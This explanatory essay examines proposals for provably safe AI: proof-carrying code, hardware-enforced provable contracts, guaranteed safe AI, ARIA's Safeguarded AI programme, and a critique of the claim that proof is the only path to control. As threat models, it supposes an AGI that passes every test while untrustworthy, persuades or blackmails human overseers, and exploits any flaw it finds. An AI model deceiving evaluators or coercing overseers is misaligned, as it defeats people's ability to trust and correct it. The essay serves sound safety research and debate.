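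In a later essay, *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro suggests that AI could help here too. Engineering, physics and economics already have manuals and textbooks full of rules in ordinary language, and language models can translate such text into formal statements, a process called autoformalisation. The formal version is usually four to ten times as long as the original.

### Why the deployed system would not be a neural network

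The authors expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. They would use neural networks to make discoveries and ordinary verified software to carry out tasks. They call this part of their plan controversial themselves.

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect this to make the software slower or weaker, because they think the great advantage of neural networks is in learning. A small change to one of a network's huge number of adjustable values usually changes its performance only slightly, so training can improve the network bit by bit, through changes that reduce its errors. A Python program can't be trained this way, because changing one character usually breaks it. But once training has found a good algorithm, they argue, conventional software can run it as efficiently as the network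 does.

Someone still has to get the algorithm out of the network, and they describe two ways of doing so.

One approach is to have the AI write down what it knows. Human brains are black boxes too, yet physicists have expressed the motion of falling objects in equations that anyone can turn into a program. Language models already write code, and could eventually write proofs to go with it. But the paper warns that relying on this method is dangerous. Humans are the only species that can explain their own knowledge fairly well, so an AI may need to reach human level before it can do the same, and some researchers think that will be too late.

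Tegmark was more hopeful about this method in a 2025 talk. He said that cats can't code at all, while people can put a modest fraction of what they know into programs. He conjectured that this fraction grows with intelligence, so a system close to superintelligence would be very good at exporting its knowledge as verified code. If he is right, extracting a system's knowledge gets easier as AI gets more dangerous. He also compared deploying a neural network to sending an AI researcher to steer a rocket because the researcher had invented a new steering algorithm. He thought it more sensible to ask for the algorithm as code and then verify it.

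The other way is to have a second AI study the first one's network from the inside. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how trained networks work. Researchers in this field have a great advantage over brain scientists, because they can read the activity of every artificial neuron and the strength of every connection. Tegmark and Omohundro list three aims for the field: to diagnose a network's trustworthiness, improve it and guarantee it. To provide that guarantee, interpretability tools would have to turn what the network has learned into verified code.

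Tegmark gave a toy example in his 2023 talk. He and Ziming Liu had trained a small network to add binary numbers, and an automated method then turned the network into a short Python program. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) prints the program, which uses the method children learn at school. At each position it takes two digits and a carry. It writes 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and it carries 1 if at least two of them are. The researchers then proved in Dafny, a language for verified programs, that this works for all binary numbers, including those missing from the training data. They did this verification by hand.

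Tegmark also suggested why the method might work on much larger models. He thinks most of the trillion or so values in a big language model store facts, and only a small part contains algorithms. If researchers could separate the two, they would need to prove things only about the algorithms and could treat the rest as a database.

### Provable contracts

A proof-carrying program is useful only if something keeps other programs from running. Tegmark and Omohundro introduce several terms for the machinery that would do this:

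| Term | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Provably compliant system | Any system, including a social one, that provably meets a formal specification | All of the items below |
| Proof-carrying code | Software that supplies a proof that it meets its specification | A verified operating system |
| Provably compliant hardware | Hardware that provably meets a formal specification | A lock that opens only for the correct key; a plane that can't fly into buildings |
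| Provable contract | Secure hardware that checks an action against a specification before allowing it | Controls on drones, robots, AI chips or chemical synthesis |
| Provable meta-contract | Secure hardware that controls how people create and change other contracts | Voting rules; a "constitution" for contracts |

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out a payment when certain conditions hold. Provable contracts would extend this idea to physical actions. In Omohundro's description, the AI proposes an action and supplies a proof that the action obeys the contract. A proof checker, running on secure hardware or a blockchain, examines the proof. If the proof is valid, the contract carries out the action, and otherwise nothing happens.

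For a drone that must stay out of the airspace over a stadium, the contract would contain a map of the forbidden zone and a model of how the drone moves. To fly the drone, an AI would have to submit a route and a proof that the drone stays outside the zone in all winds up to a stated speed. A cleverer AI might find a faster route, but it would still have to supply the proof.

"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" compares hardware that enforces provable contracts to a law of nature. People obey ordinary contracts partly because they fear the courts, whereas a provable contract would make a breach physically impossible. Checking would take little computation, because an operating system could remember which programs it had already checked.

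They prefer this to giving the final decision to a person. Military personnel now carry out the rules for launching nuclear weapons, and an AGI could persuade, bribe or blackmail them. A small group becomes a more attractive target as its power grows. In his later essay, Omohundro adds that people think too slowly to supervise an AGI's actions one by one, so he wants humans to "define the loop" by writing the rules in advance.

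The rules would have to change over time, and meta-contracts would control how. One might specify the vote needed to amend a contract, and another might require all contracts to obey local law. At the highest level, Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a meta-contract that expresses basic human values.

An attacker could also target the hardware. Engineers already build chips that detect tampering and erase their secret keys, and Apple and Intel sell processors with protected areas for sensitive work. Tegmark and Omohundro want the same kind of protection, with proof that it holds against an attacker with specified abilities. They accept that someone with enough energy can destroy any device, but want to ensure that the attacker gains nothing by it and the rest of the network keeps working.

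They would start with nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. The chips that run AGI would be next, along with the factories that make them and their supply chains. Whoever controlled this sector could also limit how fast AI advances. They compare the resulting regime to the US Food and Drug Administration, which requires companies to show a drug is safe before selling it. Society would set the standards for AI in a similar way, but the hardware would enforce them automatically.

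They hope provable contracts will help with problems well beyond security. Companies and countries often do things that leave everyone worse off, because whoever holds back alone loses out, and many people fear that AGI will make this worse. They think a contract that made each party bear the costs it imposes on others could eliminate such dilemmas completely.

### A bioterrorist plot, checkpoint by checkpoint

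Tegmark and Omohundro borrow a scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, to show how the parts fit together. A terrorist group asks an AGI to design a deadly virus and the steps for making it. It hires a laboratory to produce the virus, releases it over a crowded area from AI-controlled drones, and uses AI accounts on social media to spread its message. Tegmark and Omohundro claim that provably safe infrastructure could stop the attack at every stage.

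The group would first need a design, but biochemical design software would produce only designs proven safe for humans, so it would return nothing.

The group might then download an open model without such restrictions. But the chips in data centres would run only AI programs with a safety certificate, which the unrestricted model would lack. Buying new chips wouldn't help, because chip factories would not sell any without provable safety checks. The proposal relies on hardware to make leaked and open models useless for harm, rather than trying to stop people from copying the files.

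If the group got a design anyway, perhaps by using old chips or human experts, it would still have to make the virus. The DNA synthesiser would not operate without a proof of safety, no matter who had designed the sequence or whether the laboratory's staff knew what it was for.

A group that had the virus would still need to spread it, but the drones' control systems would block any flight that wasn't proven safe. Finally, an account would need proof that a human was behind it before it could post, which would keep bots from spreading the message after the attack.

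The defenders could stop the plotters if just one of the early checkpoints worked. Each checkpoint needs a rule, so someone has to define "safe for humans" for a virus or a flight. Omohundro expects the first rules to be digital versions of existing ones, such as the detailed US rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. He called working out the rules essential and "not at all trivial", and thought it should be one of humanity's main activities for the next decade.

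### The argument for "only"

So far this is a case for building provable infrastructure, and someone could accept it while also relying on other methods. The only-path claim needs a further argument, which Tegmark and Omohundro base on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in all models has a proof.
2. Even the largest computers have only a finite number of states.
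3. So if a safety property of such a system has no proof, there must be some way to violate it.
4. A sufficiently powerful AGI may well find that way.
5. If the AGI is malicious, or a malicious person controls it, it will exploit the flaw.
6. So humanity needs technology for which a proof of safety exists.

A "model" in premise 1 is any situation that fits a given set of axioms. If the axioms describe a machine, the models are all the possible states and behaviors of the machine that fit the description. The theorem guarantees that anything true in every model has a finite proof from the axioms. So if "the machine never does X" has no proof, then in at least one model the machine does X. The paper warns readers not to confuse this with Gödel's better-known incompleteness theorem, which concerns statements about whole numbers that a given set of axioms can neither prove nor refute.

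Two traffic lights at a crossing illustrate the step to premise 3. Each can be red or green, which gives four possible states, and the safety property is that both are never green at once. Both lights start red, and following every change the controller allows gives a list of all the states they can reach. Either the list does not include two green lights, which proves that the safety property holds, or it does, and the series of changes leading there is the violation.

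A kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, far too many to list. But the number is finite, so the same reasoning applies, and a clever proof can cover every state without listing them. Critics dispute how much of this applies to the world outside the computer.

Premises 4 and 5 concern the adversary and reflect a security mindset. Without AGI, a flaw that no human would find in a thousand years might not matter. But the authors assume an adversary that can search for flaws far better than people can, and that many people may have copies of it. They argue that it is then unsafe to leave a flaw in place and hope that nobody finds it.

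The argument establishes at most that a proof must exist. A proof of a system's safety could exist in principle without anyone having written it down. The paper therefore adds a second argument, for why people need to have the proof and check it.

Without a proof, people would have to decide whether to trust a system on the basis of beliefs and evidence, such as test results, a good record or the word of experts. An adversary can manipulate beliefs and manufacture evidence. An AGI trying to gain people's trust could behave perfectly in every test or persuade the experts, but it could not fake a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that mathematical proof is the only source of absolutely trustworthy information in such a setting. They want humanity to have very good reason to be confident that AGI is safe, rather than for AGI merely to turn out to be safe.

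They accept that the plan is complex, that parts of it don't yet exist and that it could cost a great deal. But they compare that cost with the size of the world economy, about $105 trillion in 2023, and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. They write that losing control of superintelligence might be humanity's worst mistake ever, so anyone who proposes another approach should explain in detail how it guarantees success. They don't think passing safety tests would be enough.

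### The challenge problems

The paper ends with thirteen challenge problems, six of them about software and neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro want researchers to automate formal verification and to build a large database of correct programs with their specifications and proofs. For interpretability, they want tools that automatically extract what networks have learned, and a set of test cases with known answers. One case could be a network trained to sort lists, from which a tool would have to recover a sorting algorithm. The other two of these six problems are to extend verification to quantum computers and to probabilistic programs, where a proof might show that the chance of a bad outcome stays below a set limit.

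Five more problems concern the physical world. The most basic is to develop a theory of provably compliant hardware. Engineers can treat any physical device as a computation, but only approximately, so they would need to prove how large the errors can get. They would also need sensors that an attacker can't fool, proofs that a device will detect every physically possible kind of tampering, and networks that keep working when some of their parts fail. The fifth problem is to design chips that people can inspect for hidden flaws. In one known attack, a tiny component hidden in a chip gains a little charge each time a program runs a rare instruction, and eventually opens a back door.

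The one governance problem is to design institutions whose incentives hold up against very clever opponents. The paper warns that the first company to build superintelligence could capture its national government, and that no amount of technical safety work would help then.

The last problem is to develop useful applications, and the paper suggests several:

- "Mortal" AI would stop working after a set date.
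- "Geofenced" AI would run only in certain places.
- "Throttled" AI would run on chips that need a steady supply of digital tokens, so a regulator could slow it down by issuing fewer.
- A kill switch would use tokens that expire quickly, so that AI systems would shut down soon after the supply stopped.
- Other hardware might enforce general principles like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, or give each program access only to what it needs.

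"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" credits the throttling idea to Aguirre, a co-founder of the Institute. The idea is close to the hardware-enabled guarantees that the Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund later helped pay for.

Researchers around Tegmark soon took up some of the software problems. Michaud and colleagues, who worked on automating interpretability and were partly funded by Tallinn, cite the 2023 paper and name provably safe AI as their ultimate goal. Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues worked on the database of verified programs. For *DafnyBench* (2024), they collected 782 programs and tested whether language models could supply the hints that Dafny needs to verify them. The best model succeeded on 68%. Bursuc and colleagues, most of them at the Beneficial AI Foundation, later built a larger benchmark and ran newer models on DafnyBench. The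 best single model reached about 89%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

Progress on the physical problems has been slower. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) proposed 14 further projects in *Provably Safe AI Worldview and Projects*, including a formal model of mechanical engineering and a mechanical lock that is provably impossible to pick. Omohundro's preferred design would physically separate the part that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that a lockpicker could learn nothing about the correct key from the outside.

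Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined an invitation to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, offered to bet that nobody would make such a lock by the end of 2026. Omohundro said he wasn't into betting, but one of that paper's co-authors accepted. They agreed that success would require at least three working copies of the lock. The co-author later put the chance of winning below 10%, because no relevant project on physical systems had started in the previous six months.

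## The case for guaranteed safety as one standard among several

Eight months after publishing the only-path claim, Tegmark and Omohundro co-authored a paper that took a more moderate position, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). David Dalrymple, a software engineer who was then directing a British government research programme on the subject, led the group of 17 authors. It included Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

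*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes that AI systems come with "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees". In practice that means a number, such as an upper limit on the chance of harm, along with evidence that other people can check. A proof that harm is impossible would count, and so would a proof that it is very unlikely.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Three parts produce the guarantee. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes and issues a certificate that others can audit.

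The sorting function needed no world model because its specification mentioned only the input and the output. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of the British programme, argues that such specifications can capture a few useful properties of AI systems but not "any physical kind of safety". For example, if an AI balances an electricity grid, a verifier cannot check the claim "The chance of a blackout this year is below 0.1%" until someone has described how weather, demand and broken equipment affect the grid.

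People have to audit the world model, because the rest of the guarantee depends on it. Dalrymple thinks the world is too complicated to model entirely by hand, so he wants AI systems of roughly human ability to draft the models under the supervision of experts in each field. The framework also allows for a set of rival world models or specifications, or a probability distribution over them. If epidemiologists disagree about how a virus spreads, the verifier can require the limit on harm to hold in every model they take seriously.

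Dalrymple's version is a "gatekeeper", an AI that works out the consequences of another AI's actions and keeps that AI within agreed limits. Some frontier models would help build the world model and the specification, and others would search for proofs, which a formally verified checker would examine. A training process would adapt a powerful neural network until its behaviour was easy to verify. The deployed system could therefore still be a neural network, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro expected ordinary verified software to replace the network in most powerful systems.

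### From no guarantee to a sound proof

The authors grade each part on its own scale.

| Part | Scale | Level 0 | Further up | At or near the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0–5 | No explicit model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect; higher up, causal models that experts have audited | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law |
| Safety specification | 0–7 | No specification | A model trained on human judgements | A complete account of what all people want in every context |
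| Verifier | 0–10 | No quantitative guarantee | Various kinds of testing | A sound upper limit on the probability of harm |

An upper limit on a probability is sound if the true probability, according to the world model, can never exceed it. Level 9 on the verifier scale covers sound limits of any size, including zero. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above.

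Dalrymple first wanted his programme to produce only sound limits, but later widened it to levels 7 to 9, which let in slightly weaker estimates with "merely asymptotic correctness guarantees". Such an estimate gets as close as anyone likes to the right answer if the computer runs for long enough. But whenever the computer is stopped, the estimate may still be too low by an unknown amount, so Tegmark and Omohundro's proof checker would have to reject it.

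A high level on one scale doesn't make up for a low level on another. A proof can be sound for a simulator that nobody can inspect and still be wrong about the world. Similarly, the program that always returned an empty list had a perfect proof that it met a useless specification.

### A small chance of harm and no chance

Suppose engineers prove that a delivery drone stays out of a stadium's airspace in all gusts up to 80 km/h. The proof's implications for safety depend on the world model it uses.

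If gusts never exceed 80 km/h in the model, the probability of an incursion is zero, however many flights the drone makes. If the model includes stronger gusts on at most one flight in a million, the same proof gives an upper limit, ε, of 0.000001 on the probability of an incursion per flight.

Small risks add up. If the chance of an incursion is at most ε on each flight, whatever happened on earlier ones, the chance of *n* flights without an incursion is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, a formula the authors give in a footnote. For the drone, this works out as follows:

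| Number of flights | Highest possible chance of an incursion, with the limit of one in a million | With the proof of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 0 |

To keep the risk over a million flights below 1%, the engineers would need a limit of about one in 100 million per flight.

The zeros look much better, but they come entirely from the assumption about gusts. If one real flight in a million meets a stronger gust, the drone is in the same danger under both models. The engineers with the second model know about that danger and can decide whether to accept it.

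However, the limit of one in a million treats the weather as chance. An AI trying to reach the stadium could wait for a storm before taking off. To rule this out, the engineers would need a limit that holds for any flight times the AI chooses, which is much harder to prove. The proof of zero already covers every choice the AI could make, as long as its assumption about gusts is true, so people with a security mindset have good reason to prefer it.

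A limit also requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. In Britain nobody has done this for advanced AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, and the first is the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds. The committee wants the government to make these decisions and answer to Parliament for them. Until it does, British engineers would have to set the acceptable level of risk themselves, even if they had a perfect verifier.

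### What the authors claim about other methods

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024) argues in its abstract for the "necessity" of guaranteed safe AI and for the inadequacy of the main alternatives. It is more cautious later, saying in the body that the approach "may not be the only route" and in the conclusion that it "may be necessary". It also calls for a portfolio of approaches.

Dalrymple argues that evaluations are inadequate because they cover only a finite set of prompts. Users can also write programs that call a model repeatedly in complicated ways, and there are even more possible programs of this kind than possible prompts. He thinks red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke a model's worst behaviour, has the same weakness and takes a lot of human labour. He accepts that current methods bring "incremental benefits", but doesn't think they can ensure safety, even in combination.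 He would prefer a probabilistic guarantee that covers an infinite range of plausible starting conditions.

The 2024 paper doesn't repeat the only-path claim. The word "necessity" in its abstract refers to a family of approaches that includes probabilistic limits and verified neural networks, so someone could believe that the world needs some member of this family and still reject Tegmark and Omohundro's stricter demand for proof. But the abstract is noticeably stronger than the conclusion, and someone who read only the abstract would think the paper ruled out all other approaches.

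It's hard to tell from this whether Tegmark and Omohundro had changed their minds, because a paper with 17 authors contains what all of them were willing to sign, and the two may have believed something stronger.

Proof has a more modest role in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats formal verification as one type of evidence among several, such as expert assessment, scenario exercises and forecasts. Under its approach, the quality of a proof depends partly on how well the verified model matches the system that engineers built. The proof can't establish that match, so even when it is the strongest part of a safety case, it needs support from tests, measurements or expert judgement.

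### Russell's "provably beneficial" AI

Russell's idea of "provably beneficial" AI is quite different from provably safe AI, despite the similar name. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write down rules and machines to prove that they follow them. Russell worries that people will write down the wrong objective and that a capable machine will pursue it anyway. He wants the machine to aim at what people really prefer, to start out uncertain about what that is, and to learn from what they do. In the technical version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and a machine work towards the same goal, but only the human knows what it is.

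The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to defer. Imagine an assistant that could move its user's flight to an earlier time. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the user would welcome the change, which would be worth 10 points, and a 20% chance that the change would ruin the user's plans, at a cost of 30. Its options have these expected values:

- Moving the flight without asking: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2
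- Doing nothing: 0
- Asking first, so that the user can refuse: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The assistant therefore asks. The same reasoning can lead a machine to let people switch it off, because their wanting to is evidence that it is about to do something they won't like.

This result assumes that the assistant is unsure whether the user would welcome the change. If it were certain that they would, asking would gain it nothing, and it would go ahead without permission if asking took any effort. The result also assumes that the user knows what is good for them and answers accordingly. Asking would be less valuable if the user often refused good changes by mistake.

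"Provably" here refers to a theorem about an idealised agent in a mathematical game, whereas proof-carrying code comes with a proof about a particular program. The theorem would still be true if a real assistant had a bug that made it ignore the user's answer. The Institute's grants for work with Russell's centre therefore supported a research tradition that shares the word "provably" with Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal but takes a different approach to keeping AI under control.

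The two ideas can still work together. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024) discusses Russell's approach as part of the problem of specifying safety. Since its framework allows for uncertainty about the specification, an AI could learn roughly what people want, and a verifier could then check that its plans are acceptable under every interpretation that remains plausible.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

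Dalrymple's gatekeeper would reduce the danger from AI only if the leading developers all agreed to use something like it. In 2024 he used a simple game-theoretic model to argue that such an agreement could become stable, so that no party would gain by breaking away, if the safe route took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI along the way. He hoped a successful demonstration would convince governments and companies that both conditions could be met.

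The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gave Dalrymple £59 million for the Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024, with Bengio as scientific director, and ends in late 2027. Its original goal was to show that an AI system supervised by a gatekeeper could manage something like an electricity grid or a supply chain better than existing methods, with a quantitative safety guarantee. Late in 2025 ARIA stopped an £18 million machine-learning project, the largest part of that plan, because frontier models were improving so quickly. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had come to expect many of the necessary abilities to arrive "by default". He later became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, took over as director. Ammann writes in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international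 agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned funding call for physical systems and moved its demonstrations to cybersecurity. By December 2026 ARIA was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles. A separate team was to attack the results.

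ARIA's programme still funds research on world models, but its new demonstrations are close to the first stage of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, in which AI writes ordinary software and proves it correct. A proof about software needs a much simpler model of the outside world than a proof about an electricity grid. ARIA's change of course is therefore good evidence that verified software looked like the quicker route to results, but it does not show whether anyone can verify an AI that acts in the physical world.

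Dalrymple himself has moved further. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, lower than his earlier estimates. He still considers proof tools essential, but he no longer thinks the world will coordinate on safe uses of AI. He now places much of his hope in AI systems that recognise a shared idea of the good and form alliances to defend it. Although none of this exposes a mistake in the mathematics of guaranteed safe AI, he now relies heavily on the character of the AI systems themselves. The paper on which he was lead author argued for the "necessity" of guarantees, which were supposed to make that reliance unnecessary.

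## Does the argument for "only" hold?

Dalrymple changed his mind about politics and about the character of AI systems, but the claim that only proof gives control also rests on a separate argument. Tegmark and Omohundro start with Gödel's completeness theorem, add a hostile AGI that searches for flaws, and conclude that humanity needs proofs. The first two steps are partly right, and they make a good case for verifying far more software than people do today. But getting from "only proof gives a guarantee" to "only proof gives control" requires another premise, which Tegmark and Omohundro don't state and which is hard to defend.

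### What the completeness theorem leaves open

Tegmark and Omohundro infer from Gödel's theorem that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it in practice. But the theorem shows only that the property fails in some model of the axioms, and that model need not correspond to the machine someone built.

Take the crossing with two traffic lights again, and suppose the engineer who wrote the axioms forgot to include that both lights start red. In some models of the axioms both lights start green, so there is no proof of safety, even though the real crossing is safe. If the engineer instead described the controller correctly but left out a rusty relay that can keep a lamp on, there is a proof of safety, but the real crossing is dangerous.

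The first mistake is easy to fix by adding the missing axiom. Once the description of a finite machine is complete, Tegmark and Omohundro's inference is correct. The relay is a harder problem because no one can tell from the mathematics that the engineer left it out.

The theorem also sets no limit on how long the proof is. A machine with *n* bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states, and each extra bit doubles the number:

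| Bits of memory | Possible states | Time to visit them all at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 1 second |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |
| 300 | 2.0 × 10⁹⁰ | 6 × 10⁷³ years |

Three hundred bits hold about 37 letters of text. The number of possible states for a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 41 billion digits.

A clever proof can cover all these states without checking each one, but such a proof doesn't always exist. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, gives a reason to expect this. If every safe machine had a proof of safety not much longer than the machine's circuit diagram, two classes of problems, NP and PSPACE, would be identical. NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check, and PSPACE contains those that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory,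 however long it takes. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is larger. If so, some safe machines have no short proof of safety for even a superintelligence to find.

The best reply is that engineers can build a machine that is easy to verify, rather than trying to verify whatever machine they already have. At the crossing, they could run the power for both green lamps through a single switch with two positions, so that only one lamp can ever have current. The proof then takes one line and holds whatever the controller does, even if the controller is a neural network with billions of parameters. Provable contracts work the same way: they put a small, simple gate in front of a system that nobody understands.

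This is a good reply where a simple gate can prevent the harm. A gate can prevent two conflicting green lights because the danger depends on a single fact about the wiring. But the harm from a strand of DNA or a persuasive message depends on its later effects in bodies and minds, which a gate can't control.

### A flaw that exists and a flaw someone can find

The next step in the argument is that a sufficiently powerful AGI "may well find" any way to violate a safety property. Tegmark and Omohundro call this very likely in their introduction. But attackers face an exponential search too, and cryptography is built on making that search infeasible.

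Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Suppose the computer opens for anyone who enters a secret 128-bit key. If the specification means that no outsider can ever get in, it is false, because an outsider could guess the key. But an outsider making 10¹⁸ guesses a second would need about 11 trillion years to try all 2¹²⁸ keys, so the computer is safe even though a violation exists.

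Most modern cryptography also depends on assumptions about mathematics. The little padlock in a web browser, as Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, explains, indicates a connection built on very complex mathematical puzzles. A typical security proof has this form:

1. Suppose an attacker can break the scheme with a realistic amount of computing.
2. Then the same attacker can solve a certain puzzle, such as finding the prime factors of a huge number.
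3. Nobody can solve that puzzle with a realistic amount of computing.
4. So nobody can break the scheme.

Cryptographers prove the second line but assume the third, because many capable people have tried to solve the puzzle and failed. If someone finds a fast method, the proof is still valid, but it no longer protects anyone.

Tegmark and Omohundro rely on cryptography throughout their plan. Provable contracts would check digital signatures, tamper-proof chips would guard secret keys, and they treat cryptographers' proofs as the model for proofs about hardware. The plan therefore depends on some flaws being too hard to find, which is the kind of safety they say not to trust when they argue that provable safety is the only path.

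In 2026 researchers began to challenge such assumptions with AI. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using an AI model had found a significantly better attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They had also found a new attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 30 November Anthropic published an attack on certain lattice-based encryption schemes, which were also designed to resist quantum computers. Goldwasser writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that threatening today's systems with this attack would take a quantum computer with "astronomical" resources. Goldwasser is a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who also co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

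A separate discovery caused more alarm. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), citing private disclosures from AI companies, called for an immediate speed-up in replacing older encryption. Cryptocurrency prices plunged (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote that the weaknesses "are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed". The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and the new post-quantum standards were unaffected. But they brought forward the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027.

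Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that they also haven't said whether the discovery weakens the mathematical assumptions or breaks them completely. So outsiders can't tell how close an attacker with the same models would be to reading private messages.

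The episode supports Tegmark and Omohundro on one important point. Better AI made it possible to find existing flaws in some of the most closely studied mathematics in the world, so anyone who relies on a flaw being hard to find has to consider what next year's models will find.

But it is a problem for the claim that proof is the remedy. A messaging protocol with a machine-checked proof would have been just as exposed if the proof assumed that one of the affected puzzles was hard. The companies responded by moving to standards that rely on different mathematics, which is also assumed to be hard. Goldwasser writes that confidence in cryptography must rest on its ability to "withstand rigorous scrutiny" and to evolve after new discoveries. Such confidence is based on a record of surviving attacks, which is much like the test results and expert opinion that Tegmark and Omohundro consider too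 easy to manipulate.

Tegmark and Omohundro could reply that some cryptography needs no such assumption. If two people share a random key as long as their message, and use it only once to scramble the message, an eavesdropper learns nothing beyond the message's length, however much computing power they have. People rarely use this method because all those keys must be delivered in advance. They could also weaken the specification from "no outsider can get in" to "no outsider has more than a tiny chance of getting in with this much computing". That is sensible, but it gives up absolute impossibility and still depends on an assumption about the puzzle.

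The most defensible version of this step is that ordinary software contains many shallow flaws, such as forgotten bounds checks, and capable AI will probably find most of them. It doesn't require an AGI to find every flaw. Verification can remove whole classes of these shallow flaws, leaving the attacker with a short list of hard problems and physical assumptions. People can watch that list and replace an item when it starts to look weak. This is a strong reason to want proofs, but it doesn't rule out other forms of protection.

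### From "guaranteed" to "controllable"

Tegmark and Omohundro make their central claim in several different ways in the same paper:

| Place | Wording |
|---|---|
| Title | "the only path to controllable AGI" |
| Abstract | "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI" |
| On proof-carrying code | "the only hope for a guaranteed solution to the control problem" |
| Opening of the argument for "only" | "likely the only way to avoid existential risk" |
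| Summary | "may be the only guaranteed solution to the control problem" |

The versions about guarantees are much weaker than the other two. A seat belt might be the only device in a car with a certificate, but passengers could still survive a crash for other reasons. To get from the weaker claim to the title, the argument has to run like this:

1. Only proof can guarantee that an AGI is safe.
2. People can control an AGI only if they have a guarantee that it is safe.
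3. So people can control an AGI only by means of proof.

The second line is the missing premise. It would be true by definition if an AGI counted as controllable only when its safety is guaranteed, but the title would then mean little more than "proof is the only way to get a proof-like guarantee". That definition would also set a standard that may be impossible to meet. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* defines complete control as full predictability plus total adherence to safety requirements, and argues that nobody can achieve it. In the ordinary sense of "control", people control aircraft and power stations without proof that they will never fail.

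So the premise needs some support from the facts, and there are three places to look for it.

The best support for "only" is the adversary that Tegmark and Omohundro plan for, which would exploit any flaw it found. But this support depends on the AGI being hostile and finding whatever flaws remain. If other methods made the AGI cooperative, or kept it too weak to exploit the flaws, people could control it without a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro answer that anyone can use a copied model to do harm. That is a good objection to relying on alignment alone, but a weaker one to combining alignment with monitoring, limits on computing power and better security, none of which has to be perfect for the combination to work.

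Another possible support is that losing control of a superintelligence might be permanent. With a constant 1% risk each year, the chance of getting through a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and it keeps falling towards zero. This looks like an argument for eliminating risk altogether. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total risk over all future years is at most

1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%.

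Humanity would then have at least a 98% chance of never losing control, even though every year carried some risk. Keeping control permanently therefore requires the risk to fall quickly enough, and it's unclear whether it would. Defenders learn from near misses, but AGIs would also become more capable. A 2% chance of catastrophe is still appalling, and people might reasonably spend a great deal to reduce it, but it isn't the same as having no control.

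The third candidate is Tegmark and Omohundro's point that an AGI can manufacture evidence but can't fake a valid proof. But a proof about a physical machine is only relevant if the machine matches the proof's description of it, and people need evidence to establish that. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, imagines a DNA synthesiser that comes with a proof that it can't make anything harmful. Its owner could check every step of the proof and still not know whether the machine was wired as the proof describes, or whether it had a manufacturing defect or a back door. Finding out might require taking it apart. The user of an online chatbot can't inspect the machine at all.

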